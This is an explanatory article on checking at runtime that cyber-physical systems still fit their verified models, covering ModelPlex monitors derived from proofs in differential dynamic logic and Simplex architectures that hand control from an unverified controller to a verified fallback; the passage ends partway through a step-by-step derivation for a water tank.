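# Checking at runtime that a system still fits its verified model

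## Why does a proved-safe system still need checking while it runs?

Runtime model validation means checking, while a machine operates, that the machine and its surroundings still behave like the mathematical model used in its safety proof. It is part of the study of cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, aircraft, trains, robots and medical devices in which software controls a physical process. Engineers can prove, for instance, that a robot never drives into an obstacle, but the proof is about a model of the robot and its surroundings, and every model leaves something out. A running system therefore needs a way to detect when the model no longer describes what is happening, and a safe action to take in that case.

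Simulation is the obvious alternative to proof, but it can miss dangerous cases. In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (Muehlhauser 2014), Platzer, a computer scientist who works on proofs about physical systems, describes a model of the European Train Control System that someone had shown him. Its critical settings, such as the point at which a train starts to brake, had been chosen more or less at random from a few simulations. The chosen braking point caused a collision as soon as the speed went up a little, a case that a proof would have covered because it applies to every speed the model permits.

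*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a small example, a water tank, to show what a safety proof covers and what it does not.

### The water tank

A digital controller, the software that chooses actions from sensor readings, periodically reads the tank's water level x and sets a flow f. Positive f fills the tank and negative f drains it. The water is the plant, the physical part the controller acts on, and its level changes at the rate f. The level has to stay between 0 and a maximum m. The tank is a hybrid system because the controller changes f in sudden steps while the water level changes continuously.

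The controller may sleep for up to ε seconds and cannot react during that time, so any flow f it picks must be safe for ε seconds. The tank has room for m − x more litres, so f ≤ (m − x)/ε. The outlet drains at most 1 litre per second, so −1 ≤ f. If m is 1 litre, ε is 2 seconds and the level x is 0.6 litres, the controller may choose at most 0.2 litres per second, which would bring the level to exactly 1 litre after 2 seconds.

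Mitsch and Platzer write the tank as a hybrid program, in a small programming language that has differential equations alongside ordinary assignments. The controller's half of a cycle, ctrl for short, picks the flow:

f := ∗ ; ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)

The other half, plant, lets the water move until the controller wakes up again:

t := 0 ; { x′ = f, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }

The whole tank is then (ctrl ; plant)∗. The symbols read as follows:

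| Symbol | General meaning | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| f := ∗ | give f any real value | the controller picks some flow |
| ?(…) | go on only if the condition holds; otherwise discard this run | the flow must respect both limits |
| t := 0 | set t to 0 | a stopwatch restarts |
| { x′ = f, t′ = 1 & … } | follow the differential equations for any length of time, as long as the condition after & holds | the level changes at rate f for at most ε seconds and never drops below empty |
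| a ; b | do a, then b | decide first, then let the water move |
| ( … )∗ | repeat any number of times, including none | one control cycle after another |

The program requires the controller's chosen value to pass the test but doesn't specify how the controller chooses it. One proof therefore covers a cautious filling strategy, a greedy one and a neural network. The model also allows faster inflow than the pipes can carry. An earlier version capped the inflow at 1 litre per second, but the final test replaces that cap with (m − x)/ε, so in the model an empty 10-litre tank with a 2-second cycle could fill at 5 litres per second. This is harmless because a proof that covers extra behaviours still covers the real ones.

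### What the proof proves

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for making statements about hybrid programs. It has two operators that matter here. The box formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run. Safety needs the box. With α for one control cycle of the tank and α∗ for the repeated cycle, the claim reads:

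0 ≤ x ≤ m ∧ ε > 0 → [α∗](0 ≤ x ≤ m)

If the level starts between empty and full and the maximum cycle time is positive, then the level is between empty and full after every run. A run can stop at any moment, including partway through a cycle, so this condition also holds between sensor readings. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, can check a proof of this formula.

There are infinitely many runs, so the proof works through an invariant. Write A for the starting condition, S for the safety condition and J for the candidate invariant. J has to meet three conditions:

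- A → J: J holds at the start.
- J → [α]J: if J holds before a control cycle, it holds after the cycle, whatever the cycle does within the model.
- J → S: wherever J holds, the system is safe.

Together, these conditions prove safety by induction over the cycles. For the tank, J can be the safety condition itself, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, and only the middle condition needs a nontrivial proof. After t seconds the level is x + ft. If f is zero or negative, the level has not risen. If f is positive, then x + ft ≤ x + fε ≤ x + (m − x) = m. The lower bound needs no separate proof, because the model already includes the physical fact that the water level cannot be negative.

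The invariant J usually has to be stronger than the safety property S. For example, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) proves that a ball dropped from height H never rises above H. Knowing only that the ball is below H is not enough, since it might be moving upwards fast enough to pass H. The invariant that works is 2gx = 2gH − v² together with x ≥ 0, where x is the ball's height, v is its speed and g is gravity. The equation expresses conservation of energy.

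Platzer jokes that if you renamed the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx, the proof would still go through, but no car would be any safer. He made the same point in the interview with Muehlhauser, where he said that a mistaken model yields "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality".

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express this as an implication. A guarantee about the model, together with the assumptions that tie the model to a particular machine in a particular environment, implies a guarantee about the machine. Without those assumptions, the theorem is still true, but it applies only to the model.

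### How reality leaves the model

Suppose the tank is again at level 0.6, with room for 0.4 litres and 2 seconds until the next cycle. The proof allows a flow of up to 0.2 litres per second. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low, the controller calculates from a level of 0.5 and picks a flow of 0.25. Two seconds later the true level is 1.1, above the tank's limit of 1. The level also reaches 1.1 if the sensor is accurate and the controller picks 0.2, but the valve lets in an extra 0.05 litres per second. Mitsch and Platzer use this disturbance in a simulation of the tank. If the sensor and valve both work but the controller next runs after 3 seconds instead of 2, the level reaches 1.2.

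A fault can also make the system depart from its model, as when a valve sticks open after the controller orders it shut. The model also simplifies the physics of the tank. The equation x′ = f ignores the effect of the water level on the flow and any fluctuation in the pipes. These simplifications are deliberate, because simpler models are easier to prove things about and fast enough to compute with in real time. Finally, the controller's code may contain a bug, or the controller may have learned a strategy that ignores the limit on f.

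Other agents can also make reality depart from the model. For example, somebody could empty a bucket into the tank, and the program has no variable for that person. Platzer described a subtler case to Muehlhauser, in which his group compared its verified robot controller with one that other developers had built without verification. The unverified controller treated all obstacles as stationary and sometimes hit them. Even after the group recommended accounting for moving obstacles, the robot still collided, because the code implicitly treated walls as stationary. Something can come round a corner before the robot can see it, so the proof has to treat the corner itself as able to move. The verified controller avoided narrow doorways, which had puzzled the group's own researchers but was correct under a model in which obstacles can move freely.

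Proof was useful in that case because the attempt to prove safety exposed the assumption. But it only helps with assumptions that somebody writes into the model, and many are never written there. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024, and gave each one or more labels by kind. Assumptions about the model itself made up 53.8% of the labels, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5%. Timing, actuation and faults each made up less than 6%. The survey left out research on real-time scheduling and on security, which must lower the figures for timing and faults, and some papers include such conditions in the model without naming them. The low share for sensing is harder to justify, because every controller in those papers acts on measurements.

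Learned components widen the gap between the verified model and the running system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that verification relies on models and assumptions that engineers fix at design time, while systems that learn operate in surroundings nobody can fully anticipate.

### What to watch

If the proof depends on assumptions that may fail, the natural remedy is to monitor the running system. Checking only the safety condition S would catch the problem too late, because an alarm that sounds when the level rises above m sounds after the water has overflowed.

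Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, contrast physical systems with ordinary software. A program that violates a critical property can often stop, raise an exception and let the surrounding code clean up. A physical system cannot go back in time and try something else. Their example is a self-driving car that should always keep at least one foot from other cars. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres behind a stationary truck, it still satisfies the one-foot rule but is certain to crash. A useful check has to compare the gap with the stopping distance, which depends on speed and brakes, so the check needs a model.

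An alarm on the invariant J would also come too late. The proof maintains J through the condition J → [α]J, which covers only cycles that begin with J true. Once J is false, the proof no longer applies, even to the verified controller. For the car, an alarm on J would come earlier than an alarm on S because J would include the stopping distance. In the tank, J and S are the same formula, so the two alarms would come at the same time.

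J can also stay true while the real system does things no cycle of the model could do, because J describes what the model's cycles preserve. A generous margin in J would not fix this. Suppose the level is 0.3 and the controller shuts the valves, f = 0, but the inlet sticks open and lets in 0.2 litres per second. Two seconds later the level is 0.7. Both readings lie between 0 and 1, so a monitor on J raises no alarm. The controller orders f = 0 again, and after another two seconds the level is 1.1.

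The change from 0.3 to 0.7 showed that the system no longer fit its model, in which a level of 0.3 with zero flow can only lead to a level of 0.3. Mitsch and Platzer therefore compare successive sensed states and check whether any run of the model leads from the earlier one to the later one. This question about whether a run exists is called a diamond question. The check raises an alarm at 0.7, a second and a half before the overflow. Their 2018 paper gives an even simpler example, in which a quantity follows x′ = x² + x. Readings of 2 and then 3 fit the model, because x grows from 2 and passes through 3. A drop from 2 to a lower value does not fit the model, even if the lower value is harmless.

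Unlike the other candidates, the transition check also lets us apply the proof to the run we observe. If the system starts where A holds, and every observed step is one the model can take, then the steps together form a run of the model. The box formula covers all runs of the model, including this one. We still need to turn the diamond question into arithmetic that a small computer can evaluate in time, which ModelPlex does by proof, and to have a fallback controller ready for when the answer is no.

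The check has limits. If the tank's stuck valve lets in 0.5 litres per second, the level rises from 0.3 to 1.3 within a single cycle, and the alarm comes too late to prevent a flood. Ruling that out requires a bound on how far the physics can deviate from the model. The check can also miss a flood if the sensor always reads 0.1 too low. The sensor can then report 0.5 and then 1.0, exactly as the model predicts for a flow of 0.25 litres per second, while the true level reaches 1.1, which is above the maximum.

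In *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, Platzer considers what monitoring can do for each part of the formula A → [(ctrl; plant)∗]S. If the starting condition A is measurable, it is easy to check, and the machine can be kept from switching on if A fails. For ctrl, the controller's part of the cycle, a monitor can inspect each decision and override a bad one before it takes effect. The plant, the physical part, has no source code to inspect, so the monitor can only observe its behavior, compare it with the model and trigger the best fallback available. Monitoring the safety property S is too late, because it detects a violation only after it has happened. S may also be the wrong property, in which case the proof is valid but doesn't establish the safety that was intended.

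### What it means to fit the model

A real system fits a model if it reaches only states that the model can reach from the same start. In symbols this is ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α∗), where γ is the real system, α∗ is the model, and ρ gives the set of before-and-after pairs of states that a system can produce. The real system need not do everything the model can, so a tank controller that never uses more than half the permitted inflow, f ≤ (m − x)/(2ε), fits. A controller that runs more often than every ε seconds also fits, but one that runs less often does not.

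We can prove such an inclusion between two programs in advance. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses proofs of this kind, called refinements, to carry safety from one hybrid program to another. Nobody has the program that the real tank runs, so we can't prove the inclusion in advance for the tank, and the comparison has to wait for measurements.

A system can fail to fit its model even when it errs on the safe side. The tank model allows the controller a range of flows but requires the water level to follow one exact equation. A tank with a slow leak is less likely to overflow than a sound one, yet it does not fit the model because its level falls below x + ft. Similarly, Platzer assumes in his proof that a ball loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, so they violate the monitors derived from that model even though they stay well below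 H. A model for a real machine therefore has to allow a range of behavior wherever the machine will vary.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) measured how much slack is needed for Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove properties of a simplified model of a vehicle steering towards a waypoint, then ran Autoware on 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators. He split the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending at a target waypoint, and tested whether the start and every control step met the model's conditions.

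With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, 83.9% of the stretches in the simpler simulator met all the conditions and reached their target. Another 9.4% started outside the model's initial condition, and nearly 7% broke a condition along the way. In the simulator with a physics engine, the shares were 77.3%, 11.2% and 11.5%. No stretch that met all the conditions missed its target in either simulator, at any tolerance. About 1% of all stretches broke a condition and still reached their target, so leaving the model removes the guarantee but doesn't always lead to failure.

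The figures depend heavily on the tolerance. At 5 centimetres, the share of tasks that met every condition and arrived fell to 63.9% in the simpler simulator and 43.7% in the other. The figures may also be somewhat too high, because they exclude tasks that failed without producing a log, 7 in one simulator and 19 in the other. Autoware's settings limit the controller's acceleration output to 1 metre per second squared in either direction. Ishii allowed up to 1.5 in the model to cover most of the outliers in the logs, but values of up to 2.5 still occurred.

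## How does a Simplex architecture decide when to hand over control?

Detecting a problem helps only if a safe action is still available. The Simplex architecture is the usual way to keep one available. It pairs an advanced but unverified controller with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module chooses between them in every control cycle. The module has to switch while the fallback can still keep the system safe, but switching earlier than necessary wastes the advanced controller's abilities.

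### From safe upgrades to flight control

Simplex began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the need with a factory where the research department had improved a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install the improvement. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

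Sha and colleagues let redundant controllers behave differently, as long as each one keeps the plant within its requirements. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin are redundant in this sense, because either keeps a passenger alive. Running copies of a program on several computers and taking a majority vote does not make upgrades safe. The old copies outvote a new version until most of the computers run it, and then a bug in the new version makes the system fail.

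In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over without constant correction. Audience members could put any bugs they liked into the control software while it ran. Their changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Three years later, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a deposition process used to make semiconductors.

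Lui Sha turned the design into a general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". He retells its best-known example, about sorting a list, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not a faster and more complicated program. They run the fast program first, through a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A quick pass then checks that the list is in order. If the order is wrong, or a timer runs out, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person took that program's place.

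Sorting is easier than control because the system can check whether a list is in order and, if it isn't, start again from the original list. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Sha proposes checking the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the system may carry out the command even if it is a mistake.

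Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

### What has to be trusted

Only the fallback and the decision module need to be proven correct. The fallback doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls fundamental to Simplex. For example, a car's fallback might only be able to brake.

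The computer also has to protect the trusted parts from the advanced controller, which could get stuck in an endless loop and use up the processor time the fallback needs, or could overwrite the fallback's memory. Sha and colleagues therefore run each subsystem in its own memory space, and one of their two remedies for timing faults is to give the safety software higher priority. For a version with three computers, they also proved that once a violation is detectable, the group replaces the computer in charge within twice the longest sampling period.

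### Deriving the switching condition

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the condition precisely. Let s be the current state, a a proposed action and f(s, a) the state that the model predicts one time step later. Let β(s) be the action that the fallback would choose, and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

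- R contains no state in U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R.

R is an invariant of the model under the fallback. If the fallback takes over anywhere inside R, the system stays in R and so never becomes unsafe. The decision module must therefore switch to the fallback whenever the next state, f(s, a), would lie outside R. The current state s is still in R at that point, so the fallback keeps the system there.

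For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback is full braking. A car at speed v that brakes at b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the gap d is at least that long. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 metres.

A decision module that waits for the gap to reach 25 metres will switch too late. If it checks ten times a second, it could measure a gap of 25.5 metres, leave the advanced controller in charge, and measure 23.5 metres at the next check. Full braking from there ends in a collision at about 5 metres per second.

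The condition has to cover the distance travelled before the next check, and any speed gained on the way. If the cycle lasts at most ε seconds and the advanced controller can accelerate by at most A, it may keep control only while

d ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the distance covered in one cycle, and the last is the stopping distance from the car's speed at the end of that cycle. With ε = 0.1 seconds and A = 2 metres per second squared, the car must switch at 27.5 metres. A decision module that receives the proposed acceleration can use it in place of A and switch slightly later.

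Phan and colleagues list three general ways to build in this allowance. The designer can shrink R by the greatest distance the state can move in one step, and treat every action as unrecoverable when the state is outside the smaller region. If the model is deterministic, the decision module can simulate the proposed action for one step. Otherwise, it can compute all the states reachable within one step and check whether any lies outside R.

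### A proof for the whole arrangement

NASA researchers proved a general safety rule for Simplex in PVS, an interactive theorem prover, using an embedding of differential dynamic logic. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, write the system as the hybrid program

((?M ; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M ; β))∗

Here α is the machine under the advanced controller and β is the machine under the fallback. M is the condition for leaving the advanced controller in charge, and ∪ means that the program takes either branch. The function m changes α so that no more than τ seconds pass between tests of M. To prove that a safety condition S always holds, the designer chooses a handover condition G, from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and proves three things:

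- At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
- Every monitored run of α from a safe state ends with S true, and with M or G true.
- If G is true, S holds after any number of runs of β.

The rule does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so α can contain a neural network even if the designer knows only a bound on the network's output.

In the case study, a vehicle starts from rest and must not cross a line L metres ahead. It can accelerate at up to A and brakes at A. The attempt to prove safety revealed an upper limit on the time between checks, τ = √(L/A). With L = 100 metres and A = 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 5 seconds. In 5 seconds of full acceleration the vehicle covers 50 metres and reaches 20 metres per second, and braking takes the other 50 metres.

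More frequent checks let the advanced controller drive further. The paper's formula for the switching position subtracts a time from a speed, so it is correct only when A = 1. With consistent units, the position is (√(AL) − Aτ)²/(2A). By this formula, one check per second lets the advanced controller continue up to 32 metres, while one check every 5 seconds forces a switch at the first check after the start.

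### Computing the recoverable region

Most machines have no formula as simple as the one for braking in a straight line. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers have to work out a switching rule for each system, and most of that work goes into finding R or a safe part of it.

The classical tool is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, rather like an energy, that falls as long as the fallback is in control. A state that starts with a value below some level can never rise above it, so all the states below that level form an invariant set. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, set out the standard version for a linear model x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are now matrices and the fallback is u = Kx. The function is xᵀPx, and the designer looks for a matrix P such that

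P(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀP = −Q

for some positive-definite Q. The value then changes at the rate −xᵀQx, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The set xᵀPx ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid, and an optimisation program can find the largest one that satisfies all the limits on the state.

Checking whether a state lies in the ellipsoid takes only a few multiplications, but the ellipsoid leaves out much of the space within the system's limits. If four variables each have an upper and a lower limit, the largest ellipsoid that fits inside those limits fills only 31% of the box they form. Some of the states outside it may be unrecoverable anyway, but the decision module will switch to the fallback in all of them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no direct way to construct a trusted fallback and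 decision module for nonlinear systems.

The idea extends to barrier certificates, which are functions whose sign separates a set of safe states from the unsafe ones. Under the fallback controller, the system never leaves the safe set. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives switching conditions from such a function that take little computation to check. On a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, these conditions triggered the handover only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such checks need very little computation at runtime but become conservative when the underlying certificate is restrictive.

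A reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the model can reach. Running it offline with the fallback in control identifies the starting states that never lead to danger. It also handles systems that jump between modes, which a single ellipsoid handles badly. Engineers have used it to automatically generate verified sandboxes, which are wrappers around an unverified controller that take over before it can violate a safety property. The analysis becomes difficult as the number of variables grows, because a grid with 100 values for each variable has 100 million cells for four variables and a trillion for six.

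The remaining option is to do the analysis while the machine runs. The decision module then has to analyze only the current state, but it must finish in time. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) combines this with a region computed in advance. The advanced controller may leave the region if it first supplies a sequence of commands that leads back. The decision module simulates the sequence, stores it and uses it if the controller later fails to supply another. A small precomputed region then restricts the controller less, but each cycle may require simulating many steps.

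### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the fallback

Mehmood and colleagues do not require a verified fallback. In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes a command, and a backup planner, which may be a neural network, extends it into a complete plan for reaching safety. If the decision module finds the plan safe, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

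A plan passes the decision module's check if carrying out its commands, and then repeating the last one forever, keeps the system within its limits under every disturbance in the model. Safety follows by induction, because the system starts with a safe plan, the remainder of a safe plan is still safe, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe one. The system therefore stays safe however wrong the controllers are, as long as the decision module and its model are right. A second theorem guarantees that the advanced controller is never overridden, but it requires strong conditions: all the controller's commands are recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

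In the main case study, simulated F-16 aircraft fly towards each other across a circle. The backup planner consists of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to maintain a separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made wide detours, and the smallest separation was 5,342 feet. Black-Box Simplex reduced it to 1,600 feet. With fifteen aircraft, described by 240 variables, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet.

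That last margin of half a foot was enough because the simulated aircraft exactly followed the model that the decision module used for its checks. A real gust could use it up. The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, two seconds of computing would cover about seven seconds of flight, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would help. Running out of time would not be dangerous, but it would leave the aircraft following old plans.

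Mehmood and colleagues tested uncertainty on a simpler system of seven robots. They allowed each component of position and velocity to shift by up to 0.02 per step, and computing all reachable positions took about 2 milliseconds. The uncertainty grows along the plan because the stored commands don't react to what happens.

### Neural Simplex: giving control back

In the original Simplex design, an advanced controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed switched off until somebody re-enabled it, so one bad command could end a robot's mission. Phan and colleagues let control return automatically to the advanced controller, a neural network, and retrain it while the fallback is in charge. During that time, the network keeps proposing actions, which the system simulates instead of executing, and a reinforcement learning algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones.

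To prevent constant switching, the condition for returning control to the network is stricter than the condition for letting the network keep it. One simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. At top speed it needs 0.41 metres of clear space to count as recoverable: 0.2 for braking, 0.2 as a safety distance and 0.01 for obstacles that its sensors might partly miss. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

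The decision module intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without any protection from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results measure how well the network learned one obstacle field.

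Phan and colleagues' other main case study is a simulated artificial pancreas, which supplies insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only turn off the pump, because insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered. The network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. They had deliberately undertrained the network, which makes the improvement look larger than it would for a carefully trained one.

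Retraining makes the network less likely to need the fallback, but safety still depends on the switching condition. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) extends the PVS proof to systems that return control and applies it to three drone examples. In one, a drone must stay inside a circular airspace, and the fallback turns it back once it enters an outer ring. The ring has to be wide enough for the turn and for the distance flown before the monitor detects the drone there. A drone that moves at up to 10 metres per second in each of two perpendicular directions, and checks its position every half second, can travel about 7 metres before the fallback starts.

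### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Mitsch and Platzer object that Simplex designs assume the plant obeys its model. The car's decision module is designed for braking at 8 metres per second squared, so at 20 metres per second it hands over 25 metres from the obstacle, leaving aside the extra distance for the cycle. If the road is slippery and allows only 4, the car needs 50 metres to stop. After 25 metres of full braking it is still moving at √(400 − 2 · 4 · 25), or about 14 metres per second, when it hits the obstacle. This happens even though the decision module switched exactly when the model required and the fallback braked as hard as it could.

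A modest safety margin helps surprisingly little. If the module assumes braking b and the road allows 4, the speed at impact is 20√(1 − 4/b):

| Braking assumed (m/s²) | Gap at handover (m) | Result on the slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | impact at 14.1 m/s |
| 7.2 | 27.8 | impact at 13.3 m/s |
| 6 | 33.3 | impact at 11.5 m/s |
| 5 | 40 | impact at 8.9 m/s |
| 4 | 50 | stops at the obstacle |

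Wang and colleagues, including Sha, also raise this objection from within the Simplex tradition. They write that Simplex may stop working correctly when damage changes the physical dynamics, because its safe region is based on the old model.

Neural Simplex is open to the same objection. Its switching condition and the simulations that retrain its network both use the model, so the network would learn to rely on stronger braking than the car can achieve. Phan and colleagues leave deviations from the model to future work. The published braking example assumes one exact value for braking. The PVS framework could cover the slippery road if the designer wrote a fallback whose braking may be anywhere between 4 and 8 m/s², but the proof would then require a gap of 50 metres even on dry roads.

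Black-Box Simplex answers the objection for disturbances within the designer's stated bound. If the bound includes braking as weak as 4, the decision module rejects any plan that needs stronger braking, and the car stops in time. If the bound covers brakes at most 10% weaker than the nominal 8, the car hits the obstacle at 13.3 metres per second, as in the second row of the table. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an accurate model, but say that conventional control theory does too.

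Wang and colleagues' RSimplex comes closest to a real answer because it measures the model's error. They write the plant as x′ = Ax + Bu + f(x, t), where f is the unknown difference between the model and reality. A monitor compares the observed motion with the model's prediction to get a smoothed estimate of f, which is correct whatever the advanced controller does. The system switches when the state is about to leave the safe region, or when the estimate exceeds what a healthy plant could produce. The fallback controller then subtracts the estimated error from its own commands. Wang and colleagues prove that the state stays close to that of the ideal model, and they shrink the safe region to allow for the remaining difference. In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft with an in-flight fault, the monitor detected 99.9% of faults within 0.2 seconds.

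The proof assumes a known bound on f and no sensor or actuator failures, and these conditions matter on the slippery road. A car that cruises or brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared behaves the same on both roads, so the monitor cannot detect the difference until the fallback brakes hard. If the monitor then needs 0.2 seconds to detect it, the car has 21 metres left and needs 46 to stop. The fallback cannot brake any harder, because the tyres already provide all the available grip.

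To stop in time, the car therefore needs either a 50-metre gap whenever the road might be slippery, or some evidence about grip before it has to brake hard. A brief brake test would provide that evidence if it demands a deceleration of more than 4 metres per second squared and happens while the gap is still long enough to stop with the weaker braking.

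## How is a monitor derived from a safety proof?

A standard Simplex decision module uses the model to predict the next state but never checks whether the last prediction came true. ModelPlex adds that check. It starts from a model that engineers have proved safe and uses further proof steps to turn it into an arithmetic formula that compares two successive sensor readings. Mitsch and Platzer introduced the method in a 2014 conference paper and automated much of the derivation in the longer 2016 version.

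An engineer could write the formula for the water tank by hand, but it is easy to get wrong. The stopwatch keeps running after the program resets it with t := 0, so the right condition at the end of a cycle is 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, not t = 0. The model also keeps the level non-negative throughout the motion, so the formula must check the level at both ends of the cycle. Mitsch and Platzer mention both possible mistakes, and deriving the formula by proof avoids them.

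### From two readings to a formula

A state gives a value to every variable. The monitor must check whether some run of the model leads from an earlier sensed state ν to a later one ω, written (ν, ω) ∈ ρ(α∗). The set ρ(α∗) contains infinitely many pairs, so a computer cannot look the answer up in a stored list.

Mitsch and Platzer put the question into dL with the help of some extra variables. Every variable that the model changes gets a copy marked with a plus sign, which holds its value in the later reading. The tank model changes the level x, the flow f and the stopwatch t, so the copies are x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺. Here f⁺ is the flow the controller chose in this cycle, and t⁺ is the time since it chose. The capacity m and the cycle limit ε are constants and need no copies. The question then becomes

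⟨α∗⟩(x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

This formula is true if some run of the tank, starting from the earlier reading, ends with exactly the level, flow and time of the later one. The program does not change the plus variables, so they hold the later reading's values throughout the run. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if two states agree on every variable the program does not change, they lie in its transition relation if and only if the formula is true of them. They write Υ⁺ for the equations in the brackets, which shortens the formula to ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺.

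In principle, this is already a perfect monitor, but no controller could evaluate it in time. The controller would have to search for a number of cycles, with a flow and a duration for each, and solve differential equations as it searched. The controller therefore needs a simpler formula F.

F only has to imply ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺, not be equivalent to it, because any readings that satisfy F then fit the model. If F is stricter than ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺, it rejects some readings that fit the model, which causes false alarms but no missed departures. In the extreme case, F is the formula "false", which gives a correct monitor that always raises an alarm. A good derivation therefore keeps F as close to ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺ as possible.

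### The tank, step by step

The derivation begins by removing the loop, using the rule

⟨α⟩P → ⟨α∗⟩P

If one control cycle can reach the later reading, then some number of cycles can. The converse does not always hold, and for the tank this is the only step in the derivation that does not preserve equivalence.

The one-cycle formula requires the monitor to see every cycle. If the monitor misses a reading and compares two that are two cycles apart, it may raise a false alarm. However, this stricter formula can detect a frozen sensor that the looped formula, ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺, misses. A repeated program may run zero times, so the looped formula accepts any two identical readings. Suppose the level sensor freezes at 0.5 while the controller keeps ordering 0.2 litres per second for 2 seconds at a time. The looped formula would accept the frozen readings forever, but the one-cycle formula rejects them because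 a single cycle at that flow has to raise the level to 0.9.

With the loop gone, the prover takes the program apart piece by piece. It has a rule for each kind of statement:

| Statement | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a ; b | ⟨a ; b⟩P ↔ ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩P | some run of a must lead to a state from which some run of b reaches P |
| f := ∗ | ⟨f := ∗⟩P ↔ ∃f P | some choice of f must make P true |
| ?(H) | ⟨?(H)⟩P ↔ H ∧ P | the run survives only if H holds |
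| t := 0 | ⟨t := 0⟩P(t) ↔ P(0) | P must hold with 0 in place of t |

The rule for tests is what turns a restriction in the model into a check at runtime. In a safety proof, which uses the box, the same test gives H → P, so H is something the proof may assume. Under the diamond it gives H ∧ P, so H is something the monitor has to confirm. Applied to the tank, the rules for sequence, choice and test produce

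∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ⟨plant⟩Υ⁺ )

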